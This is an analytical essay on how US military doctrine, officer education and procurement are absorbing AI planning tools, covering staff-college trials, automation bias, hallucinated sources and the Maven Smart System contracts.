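The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate writes the broad field manuals, and the schools for each branch, called Centers of Excellence, write the more detailed ones. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* describes, for example, one school finishing a manual on using small drones while another revised a manual on defeating them. Richard Creed, the directorate's head, said that new technique manuals prompt his writers to re-examine the field manuals above them. Doctrine on AI could develop the same way, with a narrow manual on checking AI drafts appearing before a chapter in FM 5-0, the planning manual.

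Other offices then review the draft. The U.S. Army's *AR 25–30* (2021) allows senior officials at Army headquarters to formally agree or object if they oversee the draft's subject or would have duties under it.

The whole process is slow. An Army news article on the directorate, *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), describes the time it takes to write doctrine as "traditionally measured in years". The March 2010 version of FM 5-0 took three years, according to *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* (Roosevelt), and the Army rescinded it two years later.

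### The joint timetable

In November 2025, the Joint Staff introduced firm deadlines for doctrine that applies to all the services, allowing 300 days to revise a publication and 100 days to make smaller changes. In a full revision, the services and commands first have 28 days to review an outline. A writing team then has 90 days to produce a draft, followed by 120 days for comments and for a working group to settle disputes. Lawyers check the result before a senior officer signs it.

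| Route | Time to draft | Time for comments | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revision | 90 days | 60 days | Updating a whole publication |
| 100-day change | 30 days | 30 days | Updating one topic or section |
| Urgent change | Normally 14 days | 3 working days | Warning of a hazard or limitation, or following new priorities or leaders' guidance |

The urgent route could take only about six weeks. Officials have seven working days to accept a request, and the working group must meet within ten working days of the close of comments. The route would work well for warning every headquarters that a model had begun dropping tasks from orders. But a senior leader's enthusiasm for the same model would also be enough to justify using it, and reviewers would have just three working days to ask for evidence.

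The working group settles most disputes by consensus, but any voting member can call a vote. Each service and combatant command has one vote, as do the National Guard Bureau and the Joint Staff. A member that misses the meeting counts as agreeing unless it has objected in writing. An organisation that wants to block a passage needs a memorandum from a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank, and even then it may not succeed.

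Reviewers should support their comments with reasons such as "objective evidence", historical precedent, lessons learned or observed best practices. An experiment would qualify, but so would an officer's observation that something worked well in an exercise. This broad standard is sensible for much of doctrine, because nobody can run a controlled trial on how to divide authority between two headquarters. But a claim that software makes planning faster or better can be tested in a controlled trial, and reviewers could reasonably ask for one.

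The Joint Chiefs of Staff also provide a stopgap called the joint doctrine note. It isn't authoritative, normally takes about 100 days and can describe procedures that use emerging technology, so it seems a natural place for early advice on AI planning. The manual includes a model proposal for a note, in which an imaginary command has tried a new staff structure while planning and in two exercises, and reports that information sharing became more efficient. This is thin evidence by Kass's standards, since the command reports no comparison. It may be enough for a temporary note, but officials can move a note's contents into full doctrine after an annual review, and the procedure doesn't specifically require a stronger trial first.

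### What a staff can look up

Planning staffs have little approved advice on AI to consult. The captains from Fort Polk asked for an eventual AI chapter in FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, so the manual evidently had none when they wrote. The 2020 editions of the joint and Marine Corps planning manuals came out two years before ChatGPT, so any advice on language models would have to come from a later edition or a separate publication.

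The lessons centre's public catalogue shows a similar gap. Its titles from 2025 to June 2026 include at least five on drones and none on AI in planning. The centre also has a restricted site, which may hold more. The gap may simply be because armies have watched drones in Ukraine for years, and a drone that destroys a tank is easier to notice than a task missing from a draft order.

Units therefore write their own rules. The brigade at Fort Polk kept AI out of developing courses of action, while another might let a model propose them and have two officers check them. If both recorded their rules and errors, analysts could start to see which rules work, after allowing for differences between the staffs. But brigades have no duty to report this information, so much of it will probably stay in their own files.

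### The January 2026 orders

Hegseth's AI strategy added new roles to this process. AI integration leads in every service and combatant command are responsible for developing AI tools together with warfighting concepts and experiments. The Department of War memorandum also requires the Joint Staff to name a senior official to monitor the services' work on AI concepts and on streamlining workflows. This official reports to Hegseth every quarter, but Hegseth did not order anyone to publish the reports.

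An integration lead could help a good finding become doctrine, for example by making sure that a brigade's results reach the doctrine writers. But the job is to integrate AI, and a lead who reports that staffs plan better without it may appear to have failed. The Joint Staff official could balance this by including negative results in the quarterly reports.

Hegseth's memorandum also calls for redesigning TTPs as if today's AI had existed when they were first written. Doctrine writers will struggle to keep up with the tools, because the same memorandum requires the AI office to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. Several new models could arrive during a 300-day revision. Advice such as "compare the task list with the original order" would still apply, but a list of a particular model's weaknesses might be out of date before legal review.

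Hegseth's order for a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI has the most direct effect on evidence. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment carries out the review. A fair argument for it is that units are busy, and without some pressure many would carry on as before, leaving the Army with nothing to study. The review also doesn't automatically cut funding, and an organiser might persuade the director that an exercise without AI has value.

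The order could leave too few staffs without AI for a useful comparison. Suppose twenty brigades go through a training centre, and their planning times typically differ from the average by six hours for reasons unrelated to software. If ten brigades used AI and ten worked by hand, the margin of error on the difference between them would be between five and six hours. If eighteen used AI and two worked by hand, it would be about nine hours, enough to hide a large saving or loss of time. If all twenty used AI, there would be no group to compare them with.

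Organisers could still include both AI-assisted and manual staffs in one event, because the order applies to exercises as a whole and doesn't require every staff to use AI. But some useful exercises might trigger a review, such as an all-manual exercise held as a baseline for the following year, or one in which the enemy has cut the network and the staff has to plan the defence of its bridge on paper. The comparison could also become less fair over time, since officers who have always planned with AI will be out of practice at planning by hand, and AI would then look better simply because manual planning had got worse.

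The cost-assessment director could solve much of this by counting a planned comparison group as a meaningful use of AI. The AI office could write the same rule into the experimentation criteria that Hegseth ordered. Neither step would slow a unit that wants to use the tools.

### Doctrine writers with AI tools

The Army's doctrine writers have begun using AI themselves. Stenson describes a plan by Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan and Major Matthew Martinez of the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate. Everyone learns the basics, one person in each division becomes an expert, and the course for new doctrine writers now covers AI. The directorate is also working with industry on a purpose-made tool, mainly for the branch schools, which are short of writers and time.

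The results so far are modest. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take days. McMahan also described giving a model some early thoughts and getting back three paragraphs. The writers used one sentence from them, which he thought was very good.

Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* reports more ambitious uses. The doctrine writers began with CamoGPT, an Army tool, and moved on to the commercial models on GenAI.mil. McMahan asks the models to rewrite text for readers in 12th grade, the last year of American high school. He also gives a model ten, twenty or thirty reports and asks what they have in common, then has it search the manuals on TTPs for matching ideas.

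The most common hallucination he sees is an invented source. His example was a nonexistent 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in the journal Military Review. The writers catch these by looking for the source, and they show subject experts the language they draft from reports. "I'm paid to check it," McMahan said. In another case, a model based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test noticed only because they knew the subject well. Creed's rule is that people review every line a model produces.

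This rule should catch false citations, because a reviewer can check whether an article exists. It is less likely to catch a misleading summary. Suppose 28 of 30 reports praise a planning method and two describe how it failed under attack. If the model's answer leaves out those two, every line may still be true, and a careful reviewer could approve them all. Finding the omission requires going back to the reports, just as finding a missing task in a plan requires going back to the order. The directorate could ask the model separately for cases that contradict the pattern, and have a person read a random sample of the reports in full.

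### A possible circle

Militaries are starting to use AI both to write doctrine and to judge plans. In the staff college's trial, a model used doctrine manuals to decide who won each turn of a wargame. COA-GPT also gave its planner excerpts from doctrine. If a model had helped write those manuals, other models could be judged against standards that contain its mistakes.

Suppose a model summarises thirty reports and leaves out the cases in which a reserve couldn't cross a river under fire. The manual's writers use the summary and recommend keeping the reserve on the near bank. A planning tool that draws on the manual recommends the same for the bridge, and an AI umpire that uses the same manual scores the plan as a success. The staff reports that success, and the report goes into the database for the next summary. Everyone has followed the approved guidance, but nobody has tried to get a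 company across a bridge under fire.

There's no evidence that this has happened, and one sentence out of three paragraphs is a small AI contribution to doctrine. Officers also create circles like this without software when they write a manual, teach from it and mark students by how well they follow it. But people at different schools tend to make different mistakes, and an instructor may remember an exercise that contradicts the manual. The same few commercial models could end up summarising, planning and judging throughout the force, and their errors would then be more alike.

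The solution is to judge plans by something other than doctrine, such as how they fare against a live enemy force. Geronimo, for example, can attack a reserve at a bridge regardless of what the manual recommends. It would also help if the directorate recorded which passages rely on an AI summary, so that writers could return to the original reports if plans based on those passages kept failing.

### "How the Army Fights"

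In August 2026, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, set out the service's strategic direction in *The Army Azimuth* (LaNeve, 2026). He wants robotics, autonomous systems and AI to "reach formations at scale". *The Army Azimuth* was the starting point for the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), which followed two months later. The 46-page document organises land warfare around four elements: convergence, strike, close battle and endurance, according to Peck (2026) in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*.

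The document is hard to classify, but "leaders' guidance" is a better label than "doctrine". Its subtitle is "Operational Warfighting Guidance", and in the foreword LaNeve tells the Army to reinforce the approach in how it trains, educates and develops doctrine, so he evidently regards doctrine as something separate that should follow. Still, the document is official, written down and about how a force fights, which is nearly the definition of doctrine, and *Wie die US-Landstreitkräfte kämpfen wollen*, from the German reservists' association (Reservistenverband), introduces it as a new doctrine. Officers may not find the distinction very helpful, because the instruction "Put it into practice" appears above a general's signature.

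This kind of guidance let LaNeve respond to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza without waiting years for a new manual, and as vice chief he can see problems that a single brigade can't. His staff may also have consulted widely. But he did not have to put the guidance through the formal rounds of comment and objection required for a field manual, so other commands were less assured of a chance to challenge it.

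For AI in planning, the guidance gives doctrine writers a conclusion before the trials have produced much evidence. It supports this with the general observation that current conflicts show how AI and related technologies change the speed of war and the chances of surviving it. That may well be true of drones and targeting, but it doesn't help a battalion staff decide whether to let a model propose a plan. The next FM 5-0 will still have to specify which planning steps AI should help with and who checks its work, and much of the experience needed to settle those questions is in brigades that don't have to report it.

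## How findings change officer education and training

Officers who learn to plan with AI at a staff college take the method to their next headquarters, whether or not a manual describes it. Staff colleges can therefore spread both sound findings and mistakes faster than doctrine writers can.

Training teaches people a skill for a known task, such as getting a model to list the tasks in a brigade's order. Education prepares them to make decisions in situations nobody has described to them, such as whether to base a battalion's plan on the assumption that a river has no ford.

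Training and education overlap in practice. DVIDS's *AI education enhances workforce productivity* describes an Army course, AI 201, that introduces soldiers to tools such as GenAI.mil. One of the seven skills it teaches is deciding which parts of a task AI can handle and which a person should do without it, which takes judgement. But the course also urges soldiers to "develop the habit of using AI regularly". A habit makes people quicker with a tool, but it may also make them less likely to ask whether they should use it.

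### Who sets the curriculum

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff revises the policy on joint education about every four years. The latest edition appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024), the first since ChatGPT was released. Earlier editions came out in 2015 and 2020.

Schools can change a lesson without waiting for a new edition. An earlier manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff shifted the emphasis from covering mandatory topics to showing that students achieve approved outcomes. Schools document this in annual and biennial reports, but they can quickly change how they teach towards those outcomes. According to the U.S. Army, five students and instructors at its Command and General Staff College built an AI wargame in a little over a week. If a new lesson rests on a bad finding, a class may learn it and graduate before the next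 annual report.

The defense secretary can also order changes. According to the War Department, Hegseth set up a task force in March 2026 to review the standards and curriculum of the senior colleges. On 9 November he ordered a wider overhaul in a memorandum with 33 directives (Fletcher, 2026, *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*). The schools have 180 days to develop standardised wargames or examinations for the end of each course. Expanded teaching on AI should follow in the 2027–28 academic year (Parry, 2026, *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms*).

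Hegseth wants to judge each school by whether it produces leaders who will win wars. Pollock (2026) objects in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators* that officers also need to learn how to deter conflict and turn military power into lasting political advantage. The disagreement affects what a college counts as success with AI. A model that helps students write a sound attack plan in half the time looks like progress by Hegseth's standard, but Pollock would presumably also want to know whether the students had asked what the attack was meant to achieve.

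Another difficulty is that staff colleges produce much of the evidence on AI planning and also teach from it. In the Army's case, the people who built the wargame also trained the other students to use it and wrote up the results. Major Anthony Joyce, one of the instructors, wants graduates to reach their units as "immediate change agents". This is an excellent way to spread a good method, but once a college has put a method into its lessons, its faculty have a reason to hope that the next trial goes well. Having another school repeat the trial before the lesson becomes compulsory would be an inexpensive safeguard.

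### Four exercises at the Marine Corps college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year. In four of them, it gave a small number of students a tool that could run on different language models. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, based their findings on student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students were far more likely to use the tool early in planning, especially in mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu think this is because mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, which means gathering many ideas before narrowing them down. That is plausible, but the usage data also fit other explanations. Mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which suits a language model. Some students may also have tried the tool at the start and given up, since many had little experience with it and their enthusiasm soon turned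 to frustration.

The students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have improved their results, but note that these students were probably a self-selected group. Selection could explain the whole difference. For example, if five students rate the tool's answers 7 out of 10 and five rate them 3, the average is 5. If the five who gave low ratings stop using the tool, the average rises to 7, although nobody's answers have improved.

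Students also used the tool more outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when an exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and felt little need for it. When they did ask, the answers often repeated what they already knew. Team size and the time of year had also changed, so the trial can't isolate the effect of expertise, but the officer's explanation makes sense.

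### Should planning teams have to consult AI?

Chapa and Cantu recommend redesigning planning teams around the AI tool. They want templates that require teams to include AI output at set checkpoints, such as mission analysis, course of action (COA) comparison and risk assessment. Without this requirement, they expect that students will keep asking each other questions, as they did in the exercises, and that AI will remain a curiosity.

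This recommendation goes beyond the evidence. The trial showed that students used the tool less as planning went on, but it didn't show that their plans were worse as a result. A student who asks the logistics officer across the table may get a better answer than the model would give. The college measured success by whether students struggled with a new tool and learned from their mistakes, which is a sensible aim for a class but isn't evidence that the recommended rule would improve plans.

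The specialists' complaint doesn't rule out checkpoints either, because even a useful check is redundant most of the time. If a specialist overlooks one task in 20 and the model catches half of those, the model adds something once in every 40 tasks. The specialist would be right to call it redundant for the other 39, but the task it catches might be keeping the bridge fit for heavy vehicles.

Checkpoints also take time. The battalion at the river had eight hours to produce its plan. Three twenty-minute checkpoints would use one of those hours, which would be worthwhile only if they caught enough mistakes. Surveys and usage data aren't enough to work out whether they would.

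More worryingly, the trial suggests that officers may rely on AI most where they are least able to catch its errors. An artillery officer filling in as a supply planner might accept a fuel estimate that a supply officer would immediately reject. A checkpoint would be safer if a specialist reviewed the AI's answer, even if the specialist expected to learn nothing from it.

The trial justifies an experiment. In its next exercise, the college could require checkpoints for half the teams and have outsiders score all the plans. The teams should write their own analysis before they see the model's, because a suggestion can influence people even after they have found its faults. Chapa and Cantu describe the comparison in the same order.

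### "The machine said it was okay"

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when later information justifies a bigger change. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A colonel's first sketch on a map can anchor a staff with no machine involved. A staff that drops its own good plan because a model recommended a different one can be showing automation bias without anchoring.

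Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for staff officers of theater armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a whole region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of problems in an earlier game, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

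Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team adopted it and took thirty minutes of play to realise that it wouldn't work. Even then, one player defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan delayed the team's adjustments and nearly made them lose the game.

The half hour spent on the flawed plan looks like anchoring, and the player's remark is a clear example of automation bias. But the game can't show how much of the trouble came from the machine, because people also defend bad plans written by other people, especially senior people. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

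A controlled test would be simple to run with enough teams. Two groups of teams would get the same flawed plan, but one group would be told that a model wrote it and the other that an experienced officer did. If the first group took longer to drop the plan, the difference would measure automation bias. Adding a third group that planned from scratch would show how much harm a ready-made plan does, whoever wrote it.

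A second exercise, on 1 July, provides partly contrary evidence. Students on a basic course for Army strategists developed American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they clearly weren't anchored to it. However, neither they nor the model considered Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point this out.

An experienced instructor is still worth having in the room, because a model and a class can share a blind spot. Neither the students nor the model raised Taiwan when considering a crisis with China. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about a problem that has no precedent, but this is too strong. Taiwan is a familiar consideration in such a crisis, and any large model's training data must contain a great deal about it. More likely,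 nobody asked the right question and an older model didn't raise it unprompted. Nobody would conclude from the students' omission that they were incapable of such reasoning.

Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting a model, and that schools let students watch models fail before anyone uses them for real plans. An instructor could start by handing out Donovan's plan, the War College's own example, and asking the class to find what it leaves out.

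### Will officers forget how to plan?

Wilcox and Metcalf also warn that officers who routinely let machines do their thinking may lose the judgement that planning requires. The argument holds only if officers build and keep judgement through practice, AI reduces that practice, nothing else replaces it, and officers continue to need the judgement.

Officers develop judgement through practice, but much staff work does little to build it. Putting an order into the correct format teaches them little compared with deciding whether to place two companies across a river, defending that choice to the commander and seeing how the enemy responds.

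How much useful practice AI removes depends on which tasks a staff hands over to it. The brigade at Fort Polk developed its courses of action (COAs) by hand, so its officers kept the most important practice. A staff that asked a model for three COAs and picked one would lose that practice. Mission analysis is harder to classify, because searching a long order for tasks is tedious but may also be how an officer comes to understand the mission.

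People who favour AI in the schools can argue that students get other practice in place of what they lose. Students who don't spend hours on calculations can play more turns and see the consequences of more decisions, as in the Army college's wargame. This is a good argument, and it may be the right one for a school, because instructors control how students use the time saved.

The time that AI saves in planning is less certain to give officers more practice in a working headquarters than in a classroom. A commander might use it to let the staff sleep, to demand another plan or to cut the staff, and only some of these uses give officers more practice. In the classroom, students who play many turns with an AI umpire may get better at predicting the umpire than at predicting a battle.

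Officers will still need planning skill at least as long as models leave tasks out of their drafts and enemies can cut networks. A model that planned better than any staff would reduce that need but not remove it. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that a person will still have to brief the plan and take responsibility for its consequences, which is difficult for someone who doesn't understand it.

The dispute is mostly about what happens to the time AI saves. A college could test this over one academic year by randomly assigning student groups to plan by hand, to plan with AI, or to plan with AI and spend all the time saved on extra wargame turns. At the end, every group would plan one operation without AI and another with an AI draft that contained planted errors. Judges would score the results without knowing how each group had trained.

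If both AI groups did worse than the others when tested without the tool, the warning about lost skill would be right, and extra turns would not be enough to fix the problem. If only the group without extra turns did worse, AI would be safe to use in the schools as long as instructors protected practice time. If neither did worse, the worry would look exaggerated, at least for one year of use. The college should test the same officers again after a year or two in their units, because skills can fade slowly.

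The results might still leave a hard choice. Suppose officers who trained with AI scored 10 points higher than the others when the tool was available and 30 points lower when it wasn't. They would do better on average only if the tool was available more than three-quarters of the time, and an enemy would try hardest to cut the network in the battles that mattered most.

The end-of-course wargames that Hegseth ordered could provide part of this test at little extra cost if the colleges ran some of them without AI. If students always have the tool, the scores will measure the officer and the software together, and a loss of skill could go unnoticed. The Pentagon is already moving towards tests that measure the person and the software together for cybersecurity job applicants, who will do the tasks of the job against a strict time limit and can use AI, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon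 elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

### What officers learn about AI now

Before the wargame at the Command and General Staff College, students and faculty had two hours of basic instruction in using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. Captain Regina Ebell, who had used AI only casually before helping to build the tool, said the most valuable lesson was not to accept a model's first answer and to narrow it down with increasingly precise prompts. The college's School of Advanced Military Studies has also run a several-day experimental module on applying AI, developed by students.

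Two hours is enough to start using a tool but probably too little to learn when it is wrong. The Marine Corps students' frustration suggests that even getting useful answers takes longer. Chapa and Cantu recommend practice on realistic scenarios with coaching from more experienced colleagues. Captain Tyree Meadows, who led the work on the Army wargame's prompts, said leaders must know how to critique a model's output and when AI is appropriate. The U.S. Army doesn't report any test of whether the students could do either by the end.

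Outside the staff colleges, the Pentagon is making AI training compulsory in stages. Vincent reports that it will be required for the cybersecurity workforce, which has about 240,000 positions, 24,000 of them vacant. Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy said in early December 2026 that the department was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training.

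Congress had asked for something similar years earlier, in a law that called for a curriculum to give service members in relevant jobs a basic knowledge of AI. The *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020) was the Department of Defense's response. Basic training is still in preparation in 2026, which is a reason for caution about new deadlines. Most of a 2020 course would need rewriting by now anyway, because the technology has changed so much.

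The president set the latest deadline in NSPM-11, giving the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "develop and implement" an AI for National Security Curriculum. The curriculum must teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them up to date on what the most advanced models can and can't do.

There appears to have been no public notice of a finished curriculum by early December, though the two offices may have delivered one internally, since the memorandum didn't require them to publish it. The basic training that Graham describes may or may not be part of the same effort. If it is, the government missed the deadline for implementation.

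Curriculum writers will find it easier to cover the limits of models than the approved way to plan with them. An instructor can show a class an AI draft with two tasks missing and see who notices. But until doctrine specifies who should check such a draft, the instructor can only pass on the habits of one college or brigade.

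## How trial results lead to purchases

A staff college can build an AI wargame in a week, and a brigade can try a tool for a month with a vendor's help, but neither can put the tool in every headquarters or pay for it the following year. That takes a purchase, and the buyer has to decide what would justify it.

### The textbook order and its reverse

A need is a problem the force has to solve, such as staffs repeatedly sending reserve companies to bridges too late because their travel times are wrong. A requirement is an approved statement of what the force must be able to do to meet that need, such as calculate a column's travel time to within ten minutes. It doesn't have to name a product, or even call for AI. The force pays for a prototype, an early version, to find out whether the idea works. Under a production contract, it buys the finished product in quantity, which for software usually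 means licences. The Army's TITAN intelligence system reached this stage in September 2026, when the service placed $192 million of orders and expected eight systems within 18 months, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. A program of record goes further, because it has its own line in the budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan.

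In the textbook process, the requirement comes first. Companies compete to meet it, testers check the winning product against it, and then the force buys it. The main benefit is that the standard is written down before anyone has seen the product. A tool whose travel-time estimates are wrong by forty minutes fails, even if the staff liked using it.

With software, a vendor often offers a trial first, officers like the tool, other units ask for it, and only then does someone write the requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that some began with an agency's need and others with a vendor's offer. One civilian agency got a chatbot because the company selling it maintenance software had added one. GAO accepts that buying this way is faster, but warns of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable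 over time.

Trying a tool before writing the requirement also makes sense when nobody knows what the technology can do. In 2022, no staff could have written a good requirement for a language model. But a tool is unlikely to fail a requirement that someone wrote after watching it work. An author who knows that the tool's travel times are off by forty minutes can ask for "rapid estimates" without specifying how accurate they must be.

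### What changed in 2025

The Pentagon loosened the standard purchasing sequence at several points in 2025. Until then, a council of senior officers reviewed and validated the services' major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. In August 2025, the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to that system and told the council to stop validating the services' own requirements as far as the law allowed. The council would instead focus on the main problems facing the joint force, and a new board would match funding to those problems. A service that wants a planning tool can now approve its own requirement sooner, but it loses an outside body that could have questioned whether it needed the tool.

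In November, Hegseth reorganised the department's purchasing offices. New portfolio acquisition executives each run a group of related programmes and have more freedom to move money between them. The department is also to look for commercial products first.

Software has had its own acquisition route since 2020, and Hegseth made it the preferred one for software development in March 2025. DoD Instruction 5000.87, which governs this route, replaces the long requirements document with a short statement of needs. It calls for software fit for operational use within a year of the first spending on development, and new versions at least once a year after that. Users and sponsors must also judge every year whether the benefits have been worth the money. This "value assessment" would be a good opportunity to compare staffs that use a planning tool with staffs that don't, although the instruction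 doesn't require it.

The Pentagon can also buy prototypes through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are mostly exempt from the normal federal purchasing rules. Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, it can follow a prototype with a production contract without a new competition if it chose the prototype's makers competitively and they completed the project successfully. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an OTA worth up to $200 million with each of four leading AI companies, according to GAO.

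Suppose five companies compete to build a $2 million prototype of a planning tool. The winner's tool works, and the Army buys it for every brigade for $200 million. This spares the Army a second competition that might have taken a year, and it rewards the company for its risk. But the $200 million purchase then depends on how the prototype agreement defines success. Almost any tool would pass if one battalion staff only had to produce a plan with it, but far fewer would pass if ten staffs with the tool had to miss fewer tasks than ten staffs without it.

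GAO has found that OTAs risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. Another simplified route, the commercial solutions opening, is meant partly to attract new suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money spent this way in fiscal 2025. Its share was $27 million, so the unclassified total was only about $68 million.

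### Maven's contracts

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage. Around 2022, the Pentagon started dividing it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the AI office and the under secretary for intelligence. Congress held up the move, an official said (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Two things now share the name. NGA's Maven recognises objects in images and, by Palantir's account, became a program of record in 2023. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that staffs use.

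NGA officials told GAO that the department first funded the agency's Maven program without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. The officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts didn't specify what the government was owed. They have since been adding performance measures.

The Smart System's contracts grew quickly:

| Date | Step | Sum |
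|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract, at first for five combatant commands | Up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | More licences, through May 2029 | $795 million more, for a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion |
| January 2026 | An Army order, without competition | Up to $3.2 million |
| March 2026 | Order to make it a program of record by the end of September | No sum announced |

These sums are ceilings, so actual spending may be lower. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the first contract would extend the system to thousands of users. A year later, officials raised the ceiling and cited expected demand as the reason, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*.

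DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the March order, a four-page memo from Feinberg with almost two dozen instructions. The memo moves the system's administration from NGA to the AI office and its contracts to an Army enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in August 2025, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. Every combatant command was already using the system by then, although in the textbook order those standards and lines of accountability come first.

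In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University argues that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it wouldn't have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. She sees its new status mainly as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance. Her explanation is plausible, but Maven's growth shows that people wanted it, and it could have grown about as much without improving their plans.

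A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Palantir could be locked in for a decade if Maven became the military's main command-and-control platform. Maven is already moving towards that role. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that, according to the head of the AI office, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Staffs benefit from using one system instead of many, but each system Maven replaces makes it harder for the military to stop using Maven.

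The rules allow the government to buy without competition when only one company can supply what it needs. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists that reason for the Army's January order. Each sale strengthens this justification, because only Palantir can supply more Maven to people who already use it. Buyers then don't have to consider whether another tool would help staffs plan better.

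In August 2026, Feinberg went further and told officials, in a memo headed "Funding Palantir", to buy up to $243.9 million of the company's services by 31 March 2027 (The Next Web, *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*). Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that Feinberg's memo orders agencies to find uses for the software and doesn't mention the justification that the rules require. Officials may have prepared one separately. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) says the products are undisclosed, so the sum can't simply be added to Maven's total.

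The deadline for Maven's new status passed on 30 September, but no one appears to have confirmed publicly by early December that the change was complete. In November, Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't tell Vincent who was directing the Maven program, and a source said that the colonel who had held the job since the summer had left it.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum makes a vendor's ability to meet the 30-day deadline for new models a "primary procurement criterion". The rule is understandable, since the models used in the staff college and War College trials are now far behind the best.

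The services' own procedures are much slower. New software needs a security authorisation for each network it runs on, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. If a vendor released a model every two months, a staff that waited six months for authorisation would always be three releases behind. After the Army clears a tool for its office network, it may need a separate authorisation to use the tool on field equipment.

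The Department of War memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He would prefer a standing procedure that lets one service accept a model another has already certified.

The rule leaves little time for testing. It also turns the Pentagon's contract for a planning assistant into a contract for a series of models, and a trial of the first model is only limited evidence of how the fourth will perform. Suppose a brigade learns that its model often drops tasks from an order, and starts checking for that. The next release drops fewer tasks but makes more mistakes with travel times. The new model may be better overall, but the brigade is still checking for dropped tasks instead of wrong travel times. A contract could reduce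 this problem by requiring the vendor to list known changes and by letting a headquarters go back to the previous version.

The 30-day criterion may also favour the wrong supplier. A small company that spent six months adapting a model to military planning would miss the deadline, even if the adapted model produced better plans than the newest general model.

### Why high usage need not mean better plans

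Under the same memorandum, the department will rely mainly on usage and mission-impact figures to decide which AI tools to give more money and which to retire. Usage figures can mislead even when everyone counts honestly.

Suppose officers use two tools to extract tasks from military orders, and repeat each question until they get a usable answer. The first tool gives a usable answer to 80% of prompts and the second to 40%, so a thousand usable answers take about 1,250 prompts with the first and 2,500 with the second. If success is measured by the number of prompts, the worse tool will appear twice as successful.

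Counting users instead of prompts avoids that error but introduces others. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but that office would report full usage even if everyone ignored the AI's answers. The number of Maven users doubled in a year when the United States went to war with Iran. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said at a conference that people sign up once they see the system's power. Some probably do, but others may need an account because their headquarters has moved its map to Maven.

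Usage is more informative when officers can choose whether to use a tool. Busy people abandon tools that waste their time, as some of the Marine Corps students seem to have done, so a fall in voluntary use is a good warning sign. A rise is weaker evidence that a tool works well, because officers can see that it produced a draft quickly but may never notice a task the draft left out.

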